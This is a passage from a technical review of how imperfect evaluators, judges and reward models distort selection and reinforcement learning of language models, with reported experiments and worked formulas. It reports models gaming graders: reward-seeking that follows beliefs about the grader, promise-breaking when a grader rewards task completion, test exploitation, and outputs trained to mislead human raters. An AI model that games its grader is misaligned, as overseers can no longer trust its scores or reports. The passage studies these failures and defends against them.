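| Accepts wrong answers if they are long | 67% |
| Rejects most right answers to certain types of question | 77–87% |

A model learns evaluator errors tied to a visible feature of the question or answer far more than errors with no visible pattern. The evaluator's error rate does little to predict how much the model will learn. Per 100 new questions, generators trained with strict judges refused 25.5 that they could have answered, and generators trained with random rejections refused 26.6. But the strict judges' errors were concentrated on certain kinds of question, so a developer who watched only accuracy and the overall refusal rate would not have noticed the loss on those questions.

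### When fresh noise does not cancel

Independent noise averages out to its mean, and if that mean isn't zero, a consistent error remains. In 91 runs, Yue and Vance graded answers against the answer key but randomly rejected correct ones at rates from 20% to 70%, with a new random draw for each sampled answer. In 17 of those runs, the generator ended up refusing nearly everything.

The reward scheme suggests why the generator learns to refuse. If it is right 80% of the time on some question and the evaluator rejects 40% of right answers, the average reward for answering is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. That is less than the 0.5 for "I don't know", so over many updates the generator learns to say that instead. This happens even though no individual rejection is predictable, because every rejection lowers the reward for answering but not the reward for refusing.

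An ordinary answer key caused the same problem. On the dataset NQ-open, the key compared answers with short reference texts and rejected 37% to 39% of the answers that a separate audit counted as right. These rejections occurred across all kinds of questions. After training, Llama refused 70% of new questions, and four of six Qwen runs answered "I don't know" to every question.

Yue and Vance also tried an evaluator that did not judge answers by the kind of question. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each training question and treated the most common answer as correct if at least 20 samples agreed on it. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. On new questions, generators trained this way scored on average within 0.2 points of those trained with the answer key, and they refused only about a tenth of the former-state capital questions they could answer. The method did worse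 when a generator was overconfident. For Qwen on the TriviaQA dataset, answers reached 50% accuracy only when 29 samples agreed, so the cutoff of 20 rewarded many wrong answers. Developers therefore still need some labeled questions to set the cutoff.

The evidence that narrow errors stay local and patterned errors spread is strong for this task, since it includes direct changes to the verdicts. It is weaker for other tasks because all the questions had short answers, and in one attempt with a different task, about refusals, the judges' rejections didn't concentrate on categories. The KL penalty also matters, because without it between 22% and 94% of the generators' answers on new questions changed, and accuracy fell by half in two Llama runs with a lenient judge.

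### Can a model learn to aim at the grader?

None of the effects so far requires the generator to have any information about the evaluator. A generator that writes long answers because a judge overrated them will keep doing so if the judge's scoring changes, at least until further training corrects it. A generator might instead learn to infer what the evaluator scores highly and produce that. It would then shorten its answers as soon as it inferred that the evaluator scored short ones higher.

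Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a collaboration between OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research. They define it as a model representing its grader (their word for the evaluator) and basing its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards.

Reward-seeking could make evaluator errors worse in ways that the statistics of selection don't capture. Best-of-n can only pick an overrated output that the generator happens to write, and ordinary training can only strengthen behavior that has already earned a reward. But a reward-seeking model could infer that the evaluator has a weakness and exploit it, even if that weakness never came up in training. The evaluator's error rate on ordinary outputs would then be a poor guide to its error rate on that model's outputs. A held-out check might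 not help either, because the model could treat it as another grader and behave well only during the check.

Ordinary behavior can't show whether a model is reward-seeking, because a model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader act alike whenever the two want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what a model believed about the grader and measured whether its behavior followed:

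1. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos, about a world in which the grader prefers one coding style and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used a given style.

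If the grader prefers style f for the first copy and the other party prefers it for the second, the measure is

grader gap = rate of f in the first copy − rate of f in the second copy.

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's taste. The second party is necessary because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might adopt the style after predicting that users would like it too.

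*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. The gaps changed much less when the documents set users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law against each other, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to any authority. The growth in the grader gap was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but smaller and mixed on the other two.

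A second experiment looked at honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then could not finish its task without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

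In each condition, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before seeing any documents as in the 87% condition, so most of its gap came from becoming more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. This is still worrying because it suggests the honesty depended on that belief. A test in which a model could falsify regulatory reports showed a similar pattern.

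Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to have particular aims. It identified the right party for models trained to please the grader or OpenAI's leadership. But on three of four sets of tasks, it suggested that a model trained to please users slightly favored the grader, which they attribute to weak training of that model. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on programming tests. For one coding style, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

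The rise in reward-seeking during ordinary reinforcement learning may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The evidence for the rise therefore comes mainly from the o3 run.

Differences in training might explain the conflicting results. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its toy model, reward-seeking can prevail even if it starts out very rare, provided training is varied enough.

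A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose reward-seeking starts out a thousand times less likely than a narrow habit that earns the same reward in one environment, and each update multiplies the weight of every strategy that works in the current environment by 1.1. If all 100 updates use that environment, both strategies grow equally and reward-seeking stays a thousand times less likely. If the updates are spread evenly over ten environments, each with its own narrow habit, reward-seeking grows in all 100 updates but each habit grows in only ten. Reward-seeking's weight relative to each habit then rises by a factor of 1.1⁹⁰, or about 5,300, which makes it about five times as likely as each habit. Selection can thus produce reward-seeking even when the scores contain no errors. The difference in strategy becomes visible only when the grader rewards something other than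 what its designers want.

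## Whether a weak evaluator makes the effect worse for a strong generator

When a generator is more capable than its evaluator, the winning output might be more overrated than it would be with a better-matched evaluator. This could happen in three ways:

- The scores may reflect less of what makes one candidate better than another.
- A stronger generator may produce more of the outputs that the evaluator overrates.
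- A generator that can predict the evaluator's scores may produce outputs whose errors are no longer random.

Any of these can happen without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

### Quality that the evaluator cannot detect

Suppose the quality of an answer is A + B, where A and B are independent, and the evaluator can detect only A. Its score is A plus a random error. For a mathematical proof, A might be clear writing and correct algebra, and B might be whether one subtle step is valid. If A, B and the random error are all Gaussian, with standard deviations σ_A and σ_X for A and the error, the earlier derivation gives

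- true gain = κ_n·σ_A² / √(σ_A² + σ_X²)
- overstatement = κ_n·σ_X² / √(σ_A² + σ_X²)

B is missing from both formulas because it doesn't affect the score. The winner's B is only average, however many candidates there are. The table shows the results for 16 candidates when the random error has a standard deviation of 1.

| Standard deviation of A | Winner's score | True gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
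| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 0.39 | 1.58 |
| 0.3 | 1.84 | 0.15 | 1.69 |
| 0 | 1.77 | 0 | 1.77 |

Reducing the spread of A from 1 to 0.3 removes 88% of the true gain but raises the overstatement by only 35%. So an evaluator that can't detect most of the quality mainly makes selection useless. Reducing the spread further can't raise the overstatement above 1.77 in this example, but larger random errors in the evaluator would raise it without limit.

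An evaluator can become weak in this sense without changing. If a better generator stops making the mistakes the evaluator can detect, its candidates differ mostly in B.

True quality can fall if A improves at the expense of B. Suppose A is polish, B is correctness, and each extra point of polish lowers correctness by 1.5 points on average, perhaps because the generator has limited space. With 16 candidates and a standard deviation of 1 for both polish and random error, the winner has 1.25 points more polish than average and 1.87 points less correctness. Its score is still 2.50, but its true quality is 0.62 below average, so the score overstates quality by 3.12. Each added candidate lowers the winner's expected true quality, starting with the second. This can happen even though every distribution is normal, because the evaluator's error now depends on polish and so is no longer independent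 of quality.

If polish and correctness improve together in ordinary outputs and conflict only in the most polished ones, quality first rises and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* compares its results to a theoretical model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in which optimizing a measure that omits some features of quality can cause unlimited losses under certain conditions.

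*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) includes an extreme case of an evaluator that detects the wrong thing. A language model with about a billion parameters wrote 32 answers to each GSM8K problem, and different verifiers chose among them.

| Verifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (a single answer) | 20.9% |
| Checks only the format | 21.3% |
| Perfect, but with 30% of verdicts flipped | 28.7% |
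| Perfect, but with 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
| Perfect | 77.2% |

Format was only weakly related to correctness, so checking it perfectly was less useful than checking correctness with frequent mistakes.

Weak evaluators may also respond to features unrelated to quality. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) compared five verifiers on the same candidate answers to questions about videos, and the weak ones relied on an answer's position instead of the video. But whether a verifier beat a simple majority vote depended more on how much room the vote left for improvement than on the verifier's strength.

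### Are a stronger generator's mistakes harder to detect?

The best evidence that they are comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which tested every pairing of 15 language models as generator and verifier. The models ranged from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma to GPT-4o. Each wrote 64 answers to each of 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The verifiers then judged a sample of eight answers per problem from each generator, half of them correct where possible. To compare the generators fairly, the researchers used only problems that every generator sometimes got wrong when measuring how often verifiers caught mistakes.

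In mathematics, the Qwen2.5-72B verifier accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B, the stronger generator. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern in all three subjects. Weak generators often contradicted themselves or made obvious slips, whereas strong generators tended to build a consistent argument on an early mistake.

This example probably exaggerates the effect of the generator's strength. The verifier and the stronger generator are both Qwen models, and related models may share mistakes. Errors in the answer keys could also contribute, since some of the strong generator's answers marked wrong would actually be right. Neither problem easily explains why the pattern appeared with nearly every verifier.

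Mistakes that are harder to detect don't necessarily increase the overstatement, because a stronger generator also makes fewer mistakes. The next table applies the formula for evaluators that accept or reject answers, using the two false-positive rates above and assuming that the verifier accepts 95% of right answers. The generators' accuracies before selection are invented.

| Generator | Right before selection | False-positive rate | Right after selection | Accepted but wrong |
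|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 32% | 75% | 25% |
| Strong, same problems | 90% | 83% | 91% | 9% |
| Strong, harder problems | 50% | 83% | 53% | 47% |

On the same problems, the strong generator's accepted answers are wrong less often than the weak one's, although selection barely improves its accuracy. But if developers give the strong generator harder problems and keep the old verifier, almost half of the accepted answers are wrong.

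Zhou and colleagues also measured how much filtering helped on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems. Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B before GPT-4o filtered both models' answers and 2.5 points more accurate afterward, because the weaker model gained more.

Zhou and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o as verifiers and found that the difference between their gains shrank as generators improved, because both missed more mistakes. With strong generators, neither verifier raised accuracy by more than about 10 points. These results suggest that a mismatch in ability is not the main problem, since the weak verifier should then have fallen further behind the strong one as the generator improved.

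### An equally strong evaluator can be worse

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and nine sets of problems ranging from Sudoku to graduate-level science. They measured *verifier gain*, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right.

Models gained least from checking their own answers, even though a model checking itself has the same ability as the generator. Models that solved more problems didn't gain more from self-checking. Verifiers from a different model family produced the largest gains.

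Verifiers that were better at solving problems accepted slightly fewer wrong answers from other model families but more from themselves and their own family. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems strengthened this pattern. It made the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models better at solving problems and at checking other families' answers, but reduced the gain from checking their own answers.

One possible reason is that some models already check their work while solving a problem, so a second check by the same model may find little that the first missed. Lu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

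Verifier gain is a good way to compare pairs of models. Lu and colleagues tested 144 pairs by sampling up to ten answers until the verifier accepted one, and verifier gain predicted the improvement well. But if problems differ in difficulty, verifier gain can greatly overstate the improvement from unlimited sampling. In the earlier example with one easy and one hard problem, verifier gain is 52 points, but unlimited sampling adds only 22.

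### Generator size and overoptimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested whether a stronger generator is easier to overoptimize by optimizing generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was almost the same for both. The larger generator started with a higher gold score and gained less before that score peaked.

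The model with A and B could explain this result. The larger generator would gain less, with barely any change in its overstatement, if its outputs differed less in ways the proxy could detect. The experiment didn't measure those differences, so this explanation is untested.

The two generators were 100 and 500 times the size of the reward model. Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter reward model, which was larger than one generator and smaller than the other, and got similar results. This is evidence against a sudden change in the effect when a generator becomes larger than its evaluator.

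But the experiment can't show whether stronger generators make mistakes that are too subtle for the evaluator. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the same as the larger generator. If that generator's outputs had flaws that a reward model of this size couldn't detect, the gold score would not have reflected them. The experiment also used only two generator sizes, so it could have missed a gradual trend.

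*Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) found a similar fall in benefit over a wider range of sizes. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, training improved a 9-billion-parameter generator by 4.4% on average, but a 200-billion-parameter generator by only 1.9%. Better generators have less room to improve, however, so a smaller improvement is not evidence of more overoptimization.

The evaluator's size matters even when the generator stays the same. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter generator with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. With the smallest reward model, the generator tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers. Answer length was much more stable with the largest, and accuracy on the AIME25 mathematics competition was about 3% higher. The smallest reward model was as large as the generator, so a poor evaluator can cause this problem without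 being smaller than the generator.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) tried to separate the effect of a judge's ability from that of the gap between judge and generator. It compared judge-generator pairs that had the same gap but different strengths, and measured how often the judge accepted wrong answers as training went on. Generator size had an effect only with certain judges and at certain levels of false positives. Within one model family, generators learned to exploit weaker judges faster than stronger ones.

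The study's only judge smaller than its generator came from another model family and solved problems about as well as the generator, so the pairing wasn't a clean test of a weaker judge. The paper also cites two experiments closer to this question. In one, which used Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters for creative writing, the reward model's size mattered most, even when that model was already much larger than the generator. In the other, the judge started out weaker than the generator, and weakening it further sped up the exploitation. All these results fit the simpler explanation that better evaluators are harder to exploit, whether or not the generator is stronger.

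### When stronger generators exploit an evaluator less

A stronger generator may find more ways to get undeserved high scores, but it is also more likely to earn high scores by doing the task. Suppose a weak model solves 0.1% of tasks and finds an exploit in 1%, so exploits make up 91% of its rewarded outputs. If a stronger model solves 30% and finds an exploit in 3%, it exploits the evaluator three times as often, but exploits make up only 9% of its rewarded outputs.

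*Kevin* (2025), which describes reinforcement learning for writing fast programs for graphics processors, shows how this can affect training. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference program instead of writing its own. It rarely wrote a correct program itself, so the copies were probably the only outputs that earned a reward. The researchers switched to a more capable 32-billion-parameter model, which sometimes rewrote only the easy parts of a program and left the important ones to an existing library. The researchers then gave such programs no reward.

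*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores on 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The models could run the visible tests, which checked features separately. The hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but models with lower scores on the MMLU knowledge benchmark passed fewer of the hidden ones.

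Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, but it also includes ordinary failures to build a program whose parts work together. Weaker models probably fail this way more often, even when they aren't exploiting the tests. The hidden tests also miss flaws that neither set covers. Still, the gap was smaller for stronger models, which is evidence against the claim that stronger generators always have a larger gap between measured and true quality.

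The gap also grew with task size. For every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points. So a stronger model might still have a larger gap if developers use it for bigger projects.

Differences in how often models exploit their scoring may also come from training rather than strength. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6% of cases, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version with additional reinforcement learning. The review warns against attributing such differences to scale, because the models' training, prompts and tasks may differ too.

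### When the generator can predict the errors

In the Gaussian model, a candidate is equally likely to be overrated or underrated before selection, but this no longer holds if the generator can predict the evaluator's errors. Suppose the generator could write any of 16 equally good answers, its predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the actual errors, and it writes the answer with the highest predicted error. On average, that answer is overrated by 0.5 × 1.77 = 0.88 standard deviations of the error before the evaluator selects anything.

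If the generator does this for every candidate, all of them have the same expected excess. Comparing their scores can't reveal this excess, and shrinking the winner's score by the reliability would remove little or none of it. Only a held-out check that doesn't share the evaluator's errors can detect it.

A gap in ability seems most likely to matter when the generator predicts what the evaluator will accept, because a more capable generator may predict this better. There is some evidence that generators learn to do this. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) found that coding models trained on flawed tests learned to predict what the tests would accept before they began to exploit them often.

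### Human evaluators

People are evaluators too, and a generator may learn to produce mistakes that they overlook. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward approximates people's judgments. One generator, based on Llama 2 7B, chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. Another, based on Deepseek-Coder-7B, wrote programs.

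For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests. The researchers asked 45 people to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. People had three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

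| Task | Change in human approval | False-positive rate before training | False-positive rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialized reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

True accuracy barely improved. Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rates only on items that the generator got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it got wrong doesn't explain the increase. The human judges spent slightly longer on programs from the trained generator, so reduced effort doesn't explain the increase either. When the researchers used actual correctness as the reward, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often.

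A later examination of the code, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on the question-answering results. They found that the software had cut the passages so short that the generator lacked enough information to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of the examples. The reward models received the question, the answers and the argument but no passage, so they couldn't check whether the generator was right. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the original training, the generator chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

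They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and made some smaller changes. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer generator but withheld the full passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance. It didn't fall as the reward rose, though it had in their repeat of the original training. The missing text therefore explains why the generator didn't learn to answer correctly, but it doesn't fully explain the original result.

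Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although they found that the software had also cut off about a third of the programming prompts. The original researchers told them that they had deliberately limited the information, because real human evaluators also lack the time to check everything.

The dispute fits the model with A and B. Without the passage, the reward model could detect whether an argument sounded convincing but not whether it was true. Wen and colleagues' results are good evidence that training on such a reward can make mistakes more convincing to people, but weak evidence that this also happens when the evaluator can check the facts. The results also don't show whether a larger gap in ability between generator and evaluator makes the effect worse, because Wen and colleagues didn't compare generators or human evaluators of different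 ability.

### Learning from a weak supervisor's fixed labels

A strong model can sometimes learn a great deal from a weak one, but this does not necessarily mean that weak evaluators are safe. Burns and colleagues (2023), cited as related work in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, studied what a weaker supervisor can elicit from a stronger model. In their approach, the weak supervisor labels a fixed set of examples, and the strong model learns from the labels.

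The share of wrong labels does not depend on how capable the strong model is. The strong model can learn the correct pattern if the mistakes follow no pattern themselves, as with the randomly mislabeled answers described earlier.

When the supervisor instead selects among the strong model's outputs, its error rate depends on what that model writes, as Qwen2.5-72B's error rate did. So a supervisor whose fixed labels are good enough to teach a strong model may still judge that model's outputs poorly.

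The DPO results showed that fixed labels don't completely prevent overoptimization. Labeling outputs that the original labels don't cover could help, but only if the supervisor can tell which of those outputs are good.

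## Judges that score answers they may not be able to solve

Developers often ask a model judge to grade answers without giving it a reference answer. The judge can solve the problem itself and compare answers, or it can score an answer by how convincing it looks. Convincing answers are right more often than unconvincing ones, so the second method works fairly well on ordinary outputs. But it also gives high scores to wrong answers that look right, and selection then favors those answers.

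Judges grade worse when they can't answer the question themselves. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had analysts label 1,200 model answers to questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance as right or wrong. They measured each judge's agreement with the analysts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4o had to pick the right answer from pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Without a reference answer, its kappa was 0.51 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.28 on those it had got wrong. With one written by a human, the figures were 0.86 and 0.80, so the second group was not simply harder to grade.

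The errors also tend toward leniency. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to accept wrong answers when given no reference answer.

### The gap between acceptance and accuracy

Suppose a share a of the answers are right. The judge accepts a share FPR of the wrong answers (its false-positive rate) and rejects a share FNR of the right ones (its *false-negative rate*). Its overall acceptance rate is

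a·(1 − FNR) + (1 − a)·FPR.

Subtracting the accuracy a gives the gap between what the judge reports and what is true:

gap = (1 − a)·FPR − a·FNR.

If a right answer is worth 1 and an accepted answer scores 1, with wrong and rejected answers at 0, the gap between the acceptance rate and the accuracy, a, is the evaluator's average error. Among selected candidates, this gap is the average amount by which their scores overstate their value. It can't exceed 1 − a, because the false positive rate (FPR) can't exceed 1 and the false negative rate (FNR) can't be negative. Chenyu Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, uses this limit to predict where training against a judge will inflate scores most.

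The table applies the formula to a poor judge that accepts 90% of wrong answers and rejects 3% of right ones.

| Generator's accuracy | Acceptance rate | Gap | Ceiling | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 91% | 71 points | 80 points | 79% |
| 60% | 94% | 34 points | 40 points | 38% |
| 95% | 97% | 2 points | 5 points | 5% |

A judge can't overstate a generator's accuracy by much if the generator is usually right. But the judge is as bad in the last row as in the first, and filtering with it barely improves the answers. A small gap between judged and true accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a judge is good. The gap can even be zero or negative if the judge rejects enough right answers to offset the wrong ones it accepts. The largest possible gap also grows if developers move the same generator to harder problems, since its accuracy falls.

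### Self-play on grade-school mathematics

Zhou measured the gap in *self-play*, where one model writes answers, judges them and then trains on its own verdicts. Each round had three steps:

1. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions from GSM8K. Zhou turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%.
2. The same model judged each answer without a reference.
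3. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question and used DPO to train the model to prefer the accepted ones.

After two rounds, Zhou compared the final answers to all 1,319 test questions with the answer key, which neither the generator nor the judge had seen. Averaged over three runs, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 21% to 20%. Self-play thus widened the gap between acceptance and accuracy from 51 points before training to 74, close to the ceiling of 79.

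Because the same model wrote and judged the answers, training might have made the judge more lenient without changing the answers much. Zhou checked this by having the original model judge the wrong answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 questions, its false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%, so the wrong answers had become more convincing. They had also become shorter on average, so a preference for longer answers doesn't explain the change.

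A control run supports the conclusion that the judge's verdicts caused the inflation. Zhou kept the training method and data but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. The gap changed by less than 1 point, and accuracy rose by 3 points. Training on the judge's verdicts instead raised the acceptance rate by 14 points and left accuracy flat.

The gaps were much smaller where the generator was usually right. With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy was between 76% and 88% before training, and the gap after training was 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions on which the generator was 89% accurate, the judge slightly understated accuracy. These results fit the ceiling, but the judge was still unreliable after training, when it accepted 54% of wrong answers in one of the settings with reasoning.

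Zhou also tested whether other judges would catch the errors that had fooled the original one. These judges graded the wrong answers from before and after self-play, with no further training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the original judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
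| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

The larger Qwen judges accepted fewer wrong answers than the original, but their error rates also rose by at least 20 points. Judges thus often accepted the same wrong answers, which limits how much a panel can help. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the training reward, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. These figures come from one run. Over three runs, the panel's rate after training averaged 65%.

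Self-play doesn't always have this effect. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both generator and judge. In three runs the acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy, but in the other two the rate didn't rise. A replication with Llama-3.1-8B showed a weaker effect, probably because that judge accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start.

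### Best-of-16 on code

Zhou's second main experiment did not turn off reasoning, which is artificial, or use a model trained on its own verdicts, which is a special case. With its normal reasoning turned on, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The same model judged the programs without running them, and unit tests hidden from the model determined which ones worked.

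| | One candidate | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that passed the unit tests | 27% | 29% |
| Gap between acceptance and success | 20 points | 59 points |

With 16 candidates, the judge accepted the selected program for almost nine in ten problems. The share of problems actually solved barely changed, so nearly all of the additional acceptances were mistakes.

In a related test on the same benchmark, the judge accepted about 88% of working programs and 45% of broken ones, so it did better than guessing. But much of that apparent skill may have come from telling easy problems from hard ones, as with GPT-5 in Landesberg's tests. That doesn't help best-of-n, which chooses among answers to the same problem. Zhou's experiment doesn't establish whether this explains the result.

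A larger judge, Qwen3-8B, reduced the gap on the same programs, but it was still 38 points at 16 candidates. The gap also depended heavily on the judge's instructions. On the same programs, Llama-3.1-8B understated success by 11 points when told to be strict and overstated it by 72 points under more lenient wording. Zhou also found a 35-point gap on 30 competition mathematics problems, but that figure is less reliable because many of the answers were cut off or unreadable.

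### Making the judge answer first

Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of the GSM8K questions, yet it accepted most of the wrong answers after self-play. Zhou argues that seeing a candidate draws the judge toward the candidate's answer. In the proposed remedy, *solve-first judging* (also called commit-first judging), the judge writes down its own answer before comparing and accepts the candidate only if the two answers match.

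Zhou compared three sets of instructions on wrong answers from the trained generator, using the 128-question sample:

- The ordinary judge accepted 89%.
- A judge told to recompute the answer and reject when unsure accepted 71.9%.
- A judge that had to state its own answer first accepted 1.2%, even though it could see the candidate throughout.

Hiding the candidate until the judge had answered worked equally well. On the full test set, this version accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones.

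A short argument explains why the method works. Suppose the judge's answer doesn't depend on the candidate, and let s be the share of questions the judge gets right among those where the candidate is wrong. The judge can accept a wrong candidate only by producing the same wrong answer, so it must itself be wrong. Its false-positive rate is therefore at most 1 − s, however convincing the candidate is. Substituting this into the formula for the gap gives a lower ceiling:

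gap ≤ (1 − a)·(1 − s).

With a generator accuracy of 20% and a judge accuracy of 93%, the ceiling falls from 80 points to about 6. Developers can also use the argument to test whether a judge's answers are independent of the candidates it scores. The recomputing judge's false-positive rate of 71.9% is far above the 7% limit for independent answers, so its verdicts must have depended on the candidates.

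Solve-first judging also worked as a training reward. When Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with it, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. This prevented inflated scores, but the generator's accuracy stayed flat.

Some of the improvement may come from extra computation. In the experiments with Gemma, the judge that solved problems first could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge had only 256 for its whole verdict. A fairer comparison would give both the same budget. The unequal budgets don't affect the mathematical limit on false positives, but they make it less clear how much of the ordinary judge's failure came from seeing the candidate.

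Zhou had judges of four sizes write their own solution to each coding problem before judging the 16 programs for it. Solving first helped less on code, where two correct programs can look quite different.

| Judge | Gap, ordinary judging | Gap, solve-first judging |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59 points | 64 points |
| Qwen3-4B | not reported | 31 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 38 points | 23 points |
| Qwen3-14B | not reported | 23 points |

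The smallest judge did slightly worse, and most of its own solutions were wrong. The 5-point increase is within the original gap's margin of error of about 8 points. But when Zhou required the judge to write a complete program first, its gap was 66 points, a result in the same direction.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) tested the remedy on a stronger judge. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs per round for 12 rounds, and the two highest-scoring programs in each round were the starting point for the next. Half of the score came from unit tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8, which graded the programs using the documented settings of DeepEval, a popular evaluation package. A separate set of hidden tests checked whether the programs were correct, and Gozel counted a program as overrated if it scored at least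 0.8 but failed any of them.

The experiment used four small Python tasks. On two of them, Sonnet wrote correct programs from the start, so the judge had no incorrect programs to overrate. The table shows the other two tasks, with two runs per method and 96 programs per run.

| Task | Overrated, ordinary judging | Overrated, solve-first judging |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping or touching intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
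| Reading durations written as text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the interval task, the search settled on programs that also merged intervals that don't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. Opus identified the line responsible but described it as correct. When Opus had to write its own solution first, it wrote a correct one, and the problem disappeared.

On the duration task, Opus's own solution accepted badly formed text and passed only two thirds of the hidden tests. Under ordinary judging, both runs recovered, and all their programs were correct by the final round. Under solve-first judging, one run ended with programs that passed 96% of the hidden tests on average. The other ended at 67%, the same as the judge's own solution, while the evaluator's average score was 0.99. This is consistent with the limit of 1 − s, because s is zero for a task the judge gets wrong, and the limit then offers no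 protection.

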